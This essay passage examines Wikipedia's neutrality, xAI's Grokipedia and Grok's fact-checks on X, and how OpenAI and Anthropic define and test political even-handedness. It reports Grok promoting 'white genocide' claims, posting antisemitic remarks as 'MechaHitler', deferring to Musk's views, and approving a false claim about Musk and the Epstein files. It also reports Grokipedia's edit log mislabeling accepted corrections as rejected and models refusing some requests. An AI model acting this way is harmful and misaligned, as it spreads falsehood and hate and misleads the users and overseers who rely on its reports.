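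Editors have exposed organized manipulation by groups on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and the Arbitration Committee has banned people for recruiting allies outside Wikipedia. But publishing editors' names would put them at risk. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned in early 2025 to identify editors it accused of antisemitism, according to *The Forward*.

The Wikimedia Foundation has generally defended the editing process rather than particular articles. In 2021 a spokesperson replied to Sanger that editors held a variety of views and that articles tended to become more neutral as more people worked on them. Greenstein and Zhu's results support the claim about neutrality for popular articles, but this gives little reassurance to readers of articles that few people edit.

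Wikipedia is also weakest where certain groups of people rarely edit. According to the University of New Mexico, studies have consistently found that fewer than 15% of editors are women, and that articles on subjects associated with women are shorter and have fewer sources. The due weight policy can't make up for missing articles. Editors in different languages also apply the neutrality principle differently. In December 2017, the English and Hebrew editions described Jerusalem as Israel's capital, while the Arabic edition reported that Israel claimed it as its capital.

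### Wikipedia underneath the chatbots

AI companies train their models on Wikipedia, and assistants also look up and cite its articles. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the text OpenAI had collected to train GPT-3 in 2020, but about 3% of the text used in training, because the company deliberately sampled it more heavily than ordinary web pages. Companies now publish much less about their training text, so outsiders don't know the share for current models.

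Campaigners have noticed this dependence. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (November 2026) described pressure on the site as an attempt to shape what AI learns. The same month HonestReporting, a pro-Israel group, published a video arguing that anti-Israel edits influence AI answers. Both groups have an interest in making the threat sound serious, and a model that trains on Wikipedia or searches it won't necessarily repeat a particular edit. But both chatbots' answers to Judge Newsom contained the phrase from Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, which suggests that models do repeat some of the site's wording.

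In *Why Encyclopedias Are Still Important*, Sanger argues that AI assistants still need encyclopedias because people must judge what is generally known before a model can reflect it. In his experience, models often give a conventional answer to a broad question and then provide details that contradict it. He suspects they are repeating general statements from their training text. This is only anecdotal evidence, but if he is right, the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles may affect models' answers more than the qualifications further down.

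The assistants are also taking readers away from Wikipedia. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It attributed the drop to AI and search engines that answer questions directly, and to younger people looking for information on social video sites, but did not say how much each contributed. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

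The loss of volunteers is harder to measure than the loss of visits, because most readers never edit. But many editors start as readers who notice a mistake and correct it. Someone who gets the same mistake from a chatbot sees no edit button and may not know that the mistake came from Wikipedia.

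## Grokipedia and Grok's fact-checks on X

Elon Musk thought Wikipedia was too liberal and called it "Wokepedia". On October 27, 2025, his AI company, xAI, launched a rival called Grokipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Musk also controls the social network X, where people ask Grok in public whether other users' posts are true. One company runs both an encyclopedia and a very fast fact-checking service on the same family of models, and it can change either whenever it likes.

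### How Grok writes and edits articles

Musk presented Grokipedia as a way to "purge propaganda", but it was built partly from Wikipedia. He said his programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles it collected were adapted from Wikipedia under its free license, and that these were on average 90% similar to the originals. The first *Britannica* also copied a good deal at the start, so copying alone isn't a reason to distrust Grokipedia. The site had 885,279 entries at launch and more than 6 million by August 2026.

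Readers can't edit Grokipedia. They can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form, and Grok then approves or rejects it. In the first few months the typical decision took about three minutes. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions.

Before long, Grok was also submitting more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. In one case, Grok proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the idea because it would "dilute focus on notable events", a reason a human editor might give.

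But a model that reviews its own suggestions may miss errors in them. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times.

### How far the articles differ from Wikipedia's

In a *PNAS* study, researchers in Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited English articles with Grokipedia's versions. Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of them and left the rest close to Wikipedia's text. The rewritten articles were longer and more complex, and had fewer references for their length. Heavily edited articles tend to cover prominent and disputed subjects, so the share of rewritten articles may be lower across the whole site.

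The researchers also rated the political leaning of the news outlets that the articles cited. Overall, both encyclopedias drew on left-leaning outlets to a similar degree. Grokipedia's citations moved to the right on religion, history, literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). If Musk wanted to remove a general left-wing bias from Wikipedia's sources, he had mostly not done so. But a reader who checked only a few articles on topics such as football or chemistry would not have seen the change in the articles on religion.

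In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) used a program trained on newspaper articles to score the political leaning of every sentence in both sites' articles on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. Most articles on both sites leaned left on average, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six subjects. On several subjects, its sentences also split more sharply into left-leaning and right-leaning groups. Grokipedia also tended to put right-leaning material nearer the top of the article, where more people read it.

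The comparison covers only twelve articles, and the program's criteria for "left" are debatable. One Grokipedia sentence it classed as left-leaning reported that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults and renewed calls for federal action. A conservative editor would have no reason to leave that out. The scores partly measure which facts an article includes, and including facts favored by both sides may improve an article.

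### Portrayals of politicians

The study *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) to judge articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models scored the articles on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favor. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with about 30% of Wikipedia's.

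All four models, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, found more bias in it than in Wikipedia. Grok rated 66% of Grokipedia's articles and 70% of Wikipedia's as neutral, the smallest difference among the four. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians from parties on the economic right and less favorable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia was slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration.

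The researchers gave the judges a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy, which could have favored Wikipedia, but 86% of the ratings stayed the same when they repeated the test without it on 100 pairs of articles. A more serious problem is that nobody has checked whether people would give similar ratings. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the measured share of biased articles depends heavily on the choice of judge. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is more reliable because all the judges ranked them in the same order.

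*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found a somewhat different pattern among American politicians, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. By this measure, 89% of Republicans' biographies sounded more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia in February 2026, but only 53% of Democrats' did. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law against most abortions, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

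Koch and Posztos then compared the biographies with the voting records of 1,022 current and former members of Congress. The more conservative a politician's record was, the further right their biography seemed to lean, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies therefore leaned further right for the most conservative politicians and further left for the most liberal. Grok may be writing about each politician as their supporters would.

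DeWine does oppose abortion, and the program can't distinguish describing his position from endorsing it. But Wikipedia's articles describe politicians' positions too, and the difference remained among pairs of articles of similar length. Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia gave special treatment to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily. They found no sign of it, although they had only 27 such politicians to study. Musk's general views could still have influenced the site, since they tested only for favoritism toward particular candidates.

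### Whose authority the citations rest on

In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) examined what kinds of sources the two encyclopedias rely on, regardless of political leaning. In September 2026 they collected 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles with nearly 600,000 citations and used a language model to sort the citations into eight types.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
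|---|---|---|
| Average length | 10,201 words | 11,785 words |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34 | 22 |
| Share from news reporting | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Share from academic work | about 27% | about 10% |

Grokipedia made up the difference partly by citing more advocacy groups and think tanks, at 2.7 times Wikipedia's share, and more posts, forums and personal blogs, at almost five times Wikipedia's share. It cited a smaller share of academic sources in every broad subject area. In history and society, academic work made up 36% of the citations in the average Wikipedia article and 14% in the average Grokipedia article. The two encyclopedias' articles on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War were among those whose sources differed most.

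These categories describe the type of source, not its quality. A careful think tank report can be more accurate than a journal article. But most readers of an article on the Revolutionary War can't check the history themselves, so they have to judge the article by who vouches for it. Wikipedia's anonymous editors get much of their authority from the scholars they cite, while Grokipedia gets less authority from scholars.

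*What did Elon change?* examined Grokipedia at launch and reached a partly different result, finding that it relied more than Wikipedia on academic and government sources. That study sorted citations by website, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted each cited work separately, and Grok rewrote much of the encyclopedia between the two studies. The earlier study did find that articles Grok had not adapted from Wikipedia were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's versions to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable". Musk and Sanger reject many of those ratings, but the study found a similar weakness with a separate set of reliability scores.

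### Five months without a correction

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and her colleague Ronald Robertson noticed that some suggested edits to Grokipedia had been waiting for more than six weeks. To find out whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested a simple edit to the entry on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which didn't mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June. Other readers had already suggested the same change and were still waiting.

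DiResta and Robertson (2026) then examined 34,519 pages for *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* and found that decisions on suggested edits had stopped around April 24, with 13,002 suggestions still waiting. In archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date, no article's text had changed. Readers had marked nearly all the suggestions as factual updates, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those, so spam doesn't explain the stoppage.

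After Grok rewrote many articles in March, the site also relabeled a large number of approved edits in the log as "rejected", apparently because it could no longer find the passages readers had highlighted. Grok had approved ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, but nine later appeared as rejected, even though the article seemed to include them. People who relied on the log would have concluded that Grok had turned down corrections it had made.

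Thirteen readers had submitted nearly 40,000 suggestions to Grokipedia between them, and they got no public explanation when the reviews stopped. The outdated text also reached people who had never visited the site. By March 2026 AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia.

CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok began checking some articles and processing suggestions again in late September. Old print encyclopedias went unrevised for much longer than Grokipedia's five months, as Einbinder showed with *Britannica*. But their readers could find a printing date in the front of the book, while Grokipedia's form kept accepting corrections that Grok wasn't processing.

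### A fact-checker reads his own entry

In the fall of 2026, Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and now teaches journalism at Duke University, found two Grokipedia articles about himself. One merged his biography with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. In that article, Adair spent 19 years in the minor leagues and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox, then won a Pulitzer Prize for journalism.

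The other article was really about him, and he counted 32 errors in it. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented. The article was 5,600 words long, explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors.

Adair nevertheless thought Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article on him focused on trivial events, skipped more important ones and included no criticism of his work. Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and he thought it could add context and balance that Wikipedia often lacked. He suggested that Wikipedia's overworked volunteers could use AI for that kind of research.

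Two articles are a tiny sample, and Adair is unusually easy to confuse with someone else because he shares his name with a ballplayer. But few reviewers know a subject as well as he knows his own life, and most readers would have missed nearly all of the 32 errors. That makes his suggestion sensible, because an editor can check each obscure detail a model lists before publishing it. Grokipedia leaves that checking to Grok.

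Grokipedia may also have helped Wikipedia by competing with it. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that, after Grokipedia's launch, those with a Grokipedia counterpart got more visits and more human edits. The edits increased most where the two versions differed most.

### "@grok is this true?"

Far more people have seen Grok settle an argument on X than have read Grokipedia closely. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok under a post and get a public reply, usually within seconds. Over the next six months, the most common message to Grok was some form of "is this true?" Indicator, a publication about online deception, put the number of such posts at about 447,000.

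In the revised version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) count more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. In the first version, such requests made up 7.6% of all messages to the two bots. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages and classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something. About three-quarters of the users in their sample had asked Grok only once, and its replies usually reached few people besides the one who asked.

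Convenience is an obvious reason for the habit. People who doubt a post can ask Grok without leaving X, as the Indian fact-checking site Alt News pointed out. Media literacy teachers usually recommend leaving the post to check independent sources. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, complained in Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* that X's users were asking "a tool known for hallucinating" to check facts.

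Still, people often want Grok to confirm that a post is accurate, which Community Notes, X's other system for checking posts, can't do. Volunteers write corrections and X displays those that enough raters find helpful, but by rule never a note confirming a post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51% true. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked about had a displayed note. Someone who doubts a true report can therefore get an answer from Grok but usually nothing from Community Notes.

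### How often fact-checkers agree with Grok

In the first version of their study, Renault and his coauthors compared Grok's ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with each other 64% of the time. The revised version used 188 posts and three hired professionals. Grok agreed with them 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

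By that measure Grok did almost as well as a professional. But the professionals disagreed with each other on about two posts in five, which suggests that many posts had no clear answer or that the rating categories were hard to apply. A bot that gives a confident verdict on such a post may mislead people even if one of the fact-checkers would have agreed with it. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false.

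Grok does worse on fast-moving news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from June 2025. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, Grok confirmed the damage in some replies and denied it in others, sometimes within a minute. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 war with Iran, Grok missed some manipulated material but cited professional fact-checkers in other replies.

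According to Wack and Warren, only 30% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the remaining 10% gave a verdict with no evidence. Johnson's readers could look at the quotation under a definition and disagree with him, but most people who ask Grok have nothing comparable to examine.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from the bots made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Knowing that a fact-check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats react differently to it, but knowing that it came from Perplexity did not. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

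Musk's reputation probably explains much of this, because Grok's verdicts didn't favor his allies. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had done the same in earlier research.

### When the instructions changed

A language model's answers depend on its training and on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes. Twice in 2025, changes to Grok's instructions had effects visible to everyone on X.

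On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often promoted the false claim that white people there face a genocide. The next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, and that the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

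In early July xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to avoid "claims which are politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated". On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Because xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, outsiders could find the new line, and they blamed it for the posts. xAI deleted the line the same day.

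Four days later xAI apologized and gave a different explanation. It said an update had activated old code containing other instructions for about 16 hours. Under those instructions, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and was supposed to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said this led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. If that explanation is right, people who studied the published prompt were reading the wrong text. Outsiders can criticize a published prompt, but they have to take the company's word that it is complete and that Grok is using it.

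Musk could also influence Grok without anyone editing a prompt. That same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects such as abortion. xAI said Grok had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, so it had looked for the views of its company or owner. xAI then changed Grok's instructions to prevent this.

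Grok displayed those searches to users. The *New York Times* later found that xAI had also adjusted Grok's answers after Musk complained about particular ones, as CJR noted. Grok's users can't overrule Musk the way Wikipedia's editors overruled Jimmy Wales when they told him he was just another editor and left their article on Gaza as it was.

### Correcting Grok

Grok's replies on X have one advantage over a private chat with an assistant, because anyone can read them and object underneath. But an objection doesn't change the answer the next person gets. Community Notes offers little help either, because Grok's answers are replies, and volunteers rarely write notes on replies. Wack and Warren's data included 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, and only one of them had a displayed note.

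Grokipedia gives readers a fixed text, so they can all criticize the same words, but it has no talk page where they can argue and reach a compromise. Gildersleve (2025) called Grokipedia a walled garden that lacked many of Wikipedia's interactive features in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*. Adair could use Grokipedia's form to report that he never managed the White Sox, but the model that made the mistake would decide whether to correct it.

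## The rules AI companies publish for contested questions, and how models score

xAI publishes the instructions it adds to Grok's conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer documents about how they want their models to behave, including how the models should answer questions that divide people. Critics can quote these behavior rules back at the company, as editors do with Wikipedia's policies. But employees write the rules, and a user who thinks one is wrong can do little except complain.

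### OpenAI's default of objectivity

OpenAI has revised its rules, called the Model Spec, several times since 2024. In the October 27 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), the right answer depends on the kind of question. If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should give the position with the strongest scientific support. If the question is whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the assistant should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong when asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal.

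On questions with several serious answers, OpenAI wants its assistant to give the strongest arguments for each position and weight the positions by their "level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles Wikipedia's rule of due weight, but Wikipedia's editors look only at support in reliable sources. OpenAI also counts acceptance and doesn't specify whose. This matters most for moral questions, which evidence alone can't settle. Most people in Nigeria think homosexuality is morally wrong and most people in Sweden do not, so the space each view should get depends on whose opinions the assistant counts.

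OpenAI illustrates the rules with sample answers. The sample answer on raising taxes on the wealthy covers public revenue and fairness, then lost investment and capital flight, and gives no verdict. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, it may say that it has no opinions on the subject, or call the topic complex and summarize both sides. If a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, it can flip an imaginary coin.

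Some questions don't call for a balanced answer. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should simply say yes. If someone asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, it should answer "Absolutely!" OpenAI classes a reply that dwells on the country's failings and on marginalized communities as a violation. That is sensible if the user just wants reassurance, but some Americans do object to the holiday. OpenAI had to decide that their objection didn't belong in the answer, because its rule about balance couldn't settle the question.

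### Arguing one side on request

Objectivity is only the default, and the assistant should normally argue for any position a user asks it to. OpenAI's examples include an argument for limiting buildings to three stories and a reply to "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The assistant should also write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, though the sample answer begins with a note that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. OpenAI had named this principle "intellectual freedom" earlier in 2025, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

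OpenAI's rules treat refusing to discuss a divisive subject as having an agenda. Their two examples of bad answers to a question about Tiananmen Square are a flat refusal and a description of the square's monuments and place in Chinese history that doesn't mention the massacre. Researchers found both kinds of answer when they tested Chinese models.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it answers no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Buyers of the *Catholic Encyclopedia* could at least see its viewpoint in the title. OpenAI has a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customizations must not introduce biases or omissions that would undermine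 users' ability to form informed opinions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The remark is about obedience, but the same concern explains why OpenAI wants the assistant to stay neutral on euthanasia. The company can't avoid moral judgments entirely. It made one when it decided that the assistant should be neutral on euthanasia but not on slavery, and it concedes in the post that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves values. But it can keep such judgments few and publish them.

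The post says the assistant may adjust its tone to hints in the conversation, but should give up its default of objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to. A user who sounds conservative should get the same facts about gun control as one who sounds liberal. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity deliberately. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI to keep that promise, as Grok's users had to trust xAI.

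### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published the eighth version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It replaced most of the main headings, including "Seek the truth together", which had covered contested questions. The new headings are five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the old and new headings side by side.

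OpenAI kept its main rule on contested questions when it rewrote its Model Spec. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

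The larger change is in how much the model should interpret what users want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Someone who asks whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator might want a quick verdict, material for an essay or help understanding a relative's opinion. A model that works out the person's purpose will give a more useful answer, but it may guess wrong. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism. The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made.

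In an earlier update, in August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for disputed words. Someone who asks why Orbán became a dictator has assumed the contested claim that he is one, and a model that just explains his motives has accepted it too.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but generally favors cultivating good values because rules can't anticipate every situation. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and wrote it mainly for Claude to read, while OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people.

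Anthropic and OpenAI want much the same behavior on politics. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair. It asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral rather than loaded terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Claude should usually keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself, as a doctor or bank clerk would with the public. This comparison suggests that Claude may have opinions that it withholds, whereas in one of OpenAI's sample answers the assistant says it has none.

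Anthropic's main reason is that Claude talks with so many people that even a slight push in one direction could make public opinion more uniform, whereas one person pressing an opinion on friends has little effect on a country. In its constitution, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, to encourage independent thinking and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The concern is reasonable if assistants can change people's minds, which experiments have tested directly.

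Askell and her coauthors also warn against "epistemic cowardice", which means giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy or to placate someone. Claude can follow both this and the advice about keeping opinions private if it holds back only on matters of value and states facts plainly, even unwelcome ones. That is harder on a question such as whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza. As in the dispute on Wikipedia, some readers would consider a list of who holds which view fair, while others would consider it cowardly.

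Under the constitution, Claude is also supposed to treat an answer as a policy, by imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the response that would be best for the whole group. Anthropic uses this mainly for requests that might be dangerous. Most people who ask which household chemicals they shouldn't mix are curious or careful, so Claude should tell them, even though a few may mean harm.

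The exercise also suits contested definitions. The 1,000 people who ask "What is a woman?" would include language learners, schoolchildren, campaigners on both sides and people trying to catch the model out. A dictionary editor has to serve all of them with one entry, while an assistant can ask what the person needs or adapt to an earlier message. But the exercise doesn't settle how to weigh these people's interests, so two careful people could do it and choose different answers.

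### Other companies

Google has published similar guidelines for its Gemini app, which should present several viewpoints on political subjects unless the user asks for just one. In April 2025 Meta said that leading language models had historically leaned left on political and social topics, and that it wanted its Llama models to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

xAI's instructions were more suspicious of conventional sources. In July 2025 its published prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its models to give particular attention to views that reliable sources support. A model following xAI's rule could therefore give a different account of the same dispute even if both companies wanted it to be fair.

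Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026 to guide the models it develops from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft is mainly about keeping people in control of very capable AI.

### Testing with paired requests

Researchers first tested models' politics by giving them questionnaires written for people. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that this was unreliable, because models often answered differently when they were not forced to choose from a list. Questionnaires also don't resemble ordinary use, in which people mostly ask an assistant to explain, argue or write something.

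In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a test based on such requests. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of work from opposing political positions, and another language model compares the answers.

Suppose one prompt asks for a persuasive essay arguing that states should require voters to show photo identification, and the other asks for an essay arguing that they shouldn't. A model might write six confident paragraphs against the requirement, with court cases and statistics, but only three in favor, which begin by noting that fraud is rare and end by reminding the reader that many experts disagree. Each essay might look acceptable to the person who asked for it. The grader sees both and should mark the pair as uneven, because the essay in favor is shorter, has weaker evidence and contains caveats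 that the other lacks.

The test produces three measures. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which the model engages equally well with both requests. The other two are how often it acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Anthropic tested six models from five companies:

| Model | Company | Pairs rated even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
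| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much, especially since some models ran with their usual system prompts and others without. Llama's score is clearly worse, despite Meta's stated aim of explaining both sides. Llama also refused 9% of the requests, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok. Companies have since replaced all six models, so the scores don't show which assistant is fairest now.

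Anthropic designed the test, trained its own models to do well on such requests and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Its models didn't score highest, and it published the prompts so others could repeat the work. It also checked the grader against GPT-5, which agreed on 92% of the pairs. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. The two models agreed more often than the people did, but this doesn't show that they were more often right, because models that learned from similar text may miss the same faults.

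Comparing answers for symmetry also misses some kinds of bias. Two equally thin essays count as even-handed, and two equally confident essays on whether vaccines cause autism might too, although one would be false. Most of the prompts concern American politics, and a model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike while ignoring positions that neither party holds. The testers would also have left any subject they thought settled out of the 150 topics, so the test can't show whether a model treats too many questions as closed.

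### OpenAI's test

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. Its researchers wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model then graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- repeating and amplifying the user's charged language
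- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are relevant
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI's test checks single answers for faults, so it can catch some that Anthropic's paired test misses. A model that volunteers its opinion on immigration breaks OpenAI's rule even if its persuasive essays for the two sides are equally good. But OpenAI's test can't directly compare how well a model helps each side, as a paired test can.

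OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models were close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly conservative ones did. A test with only neutral questions would have understated the bias users encounter, since people often ask about politics when they are angry.

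OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes, homework and computer code. The share of political answers that showed bias would be more informative. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the estimate allows for up to 250,000 answers with signs of bias daily.

The company both defined the faults and measured them. A user who thinks ChatGPT should condemn a politician, for example, will not accept neutrality as the standard. The test is also a weak check on which facts an answer includes. An answer about crime and immigration can present both sides but cite only the studies that favor one, and a grader that doesn't know the research may not notice.

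### What users perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let users judge slant instead of defining it themselves. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), they showed about 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions and collected more than 180,000 ratings.

People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. For 18 of the 30 questions, they rated almost every model's answer as left-leaning. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people found them less slanted. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using models given this instruction.

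Because Democrats agreed, the result is hard to attribute to conservative suspicion. In the study, a simple instruction also reduced the problem, at least as readers saw it. The study used models from early 2025, which are older than most of those in the company tests.

But an accurate answer can seem slanted to readers who hold a false belief, such as that the 2020 American election was stolen, and a company that trained a model to please them would make it less truthful. Readers also can't notice the omission of facts they have never heard of. Most of *Britannica*'s readers in 1911 would probably have rated Thomas Joyce's article on race as neutral, because they shared its assumptions. Ratings are therefore better at catching loaded language than omissions or mistakes that most people share.

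These three tests measure different things, so their results can differ. GPT-5's score of 89% for treating paired requests equally is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the model seldom volunteers opinions. A model could do well on both company tests and still seem left-leaning to most Americans if it tended to choose words that Democrats use.

### Asking the public

Companies that set the standard of fairness could at least ask other people what it should be. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which compared the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people from around the world. Participants ranked several possible answers to each question about values and explained their choices. OpenAI then checked whether its rules would have favored the same answers.

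OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, it changed some passages and left others alone. For example, many participants were comfortable with political material aimed at particular groups, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale. It had good reasons for caution, but the participants were only advisers, and the company kept the final decision.

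A thousand people are also a small sample of the world, and averaging their judgments hides the disagreements that make a question contested. If 60% of people prefer one answer about abortion, the other 40% may still have a good reason to object to it. Participants could judge only the answers they were shown, so the exercise was better suited to finding unpopular rules than to learning what rules people would have written themselves.

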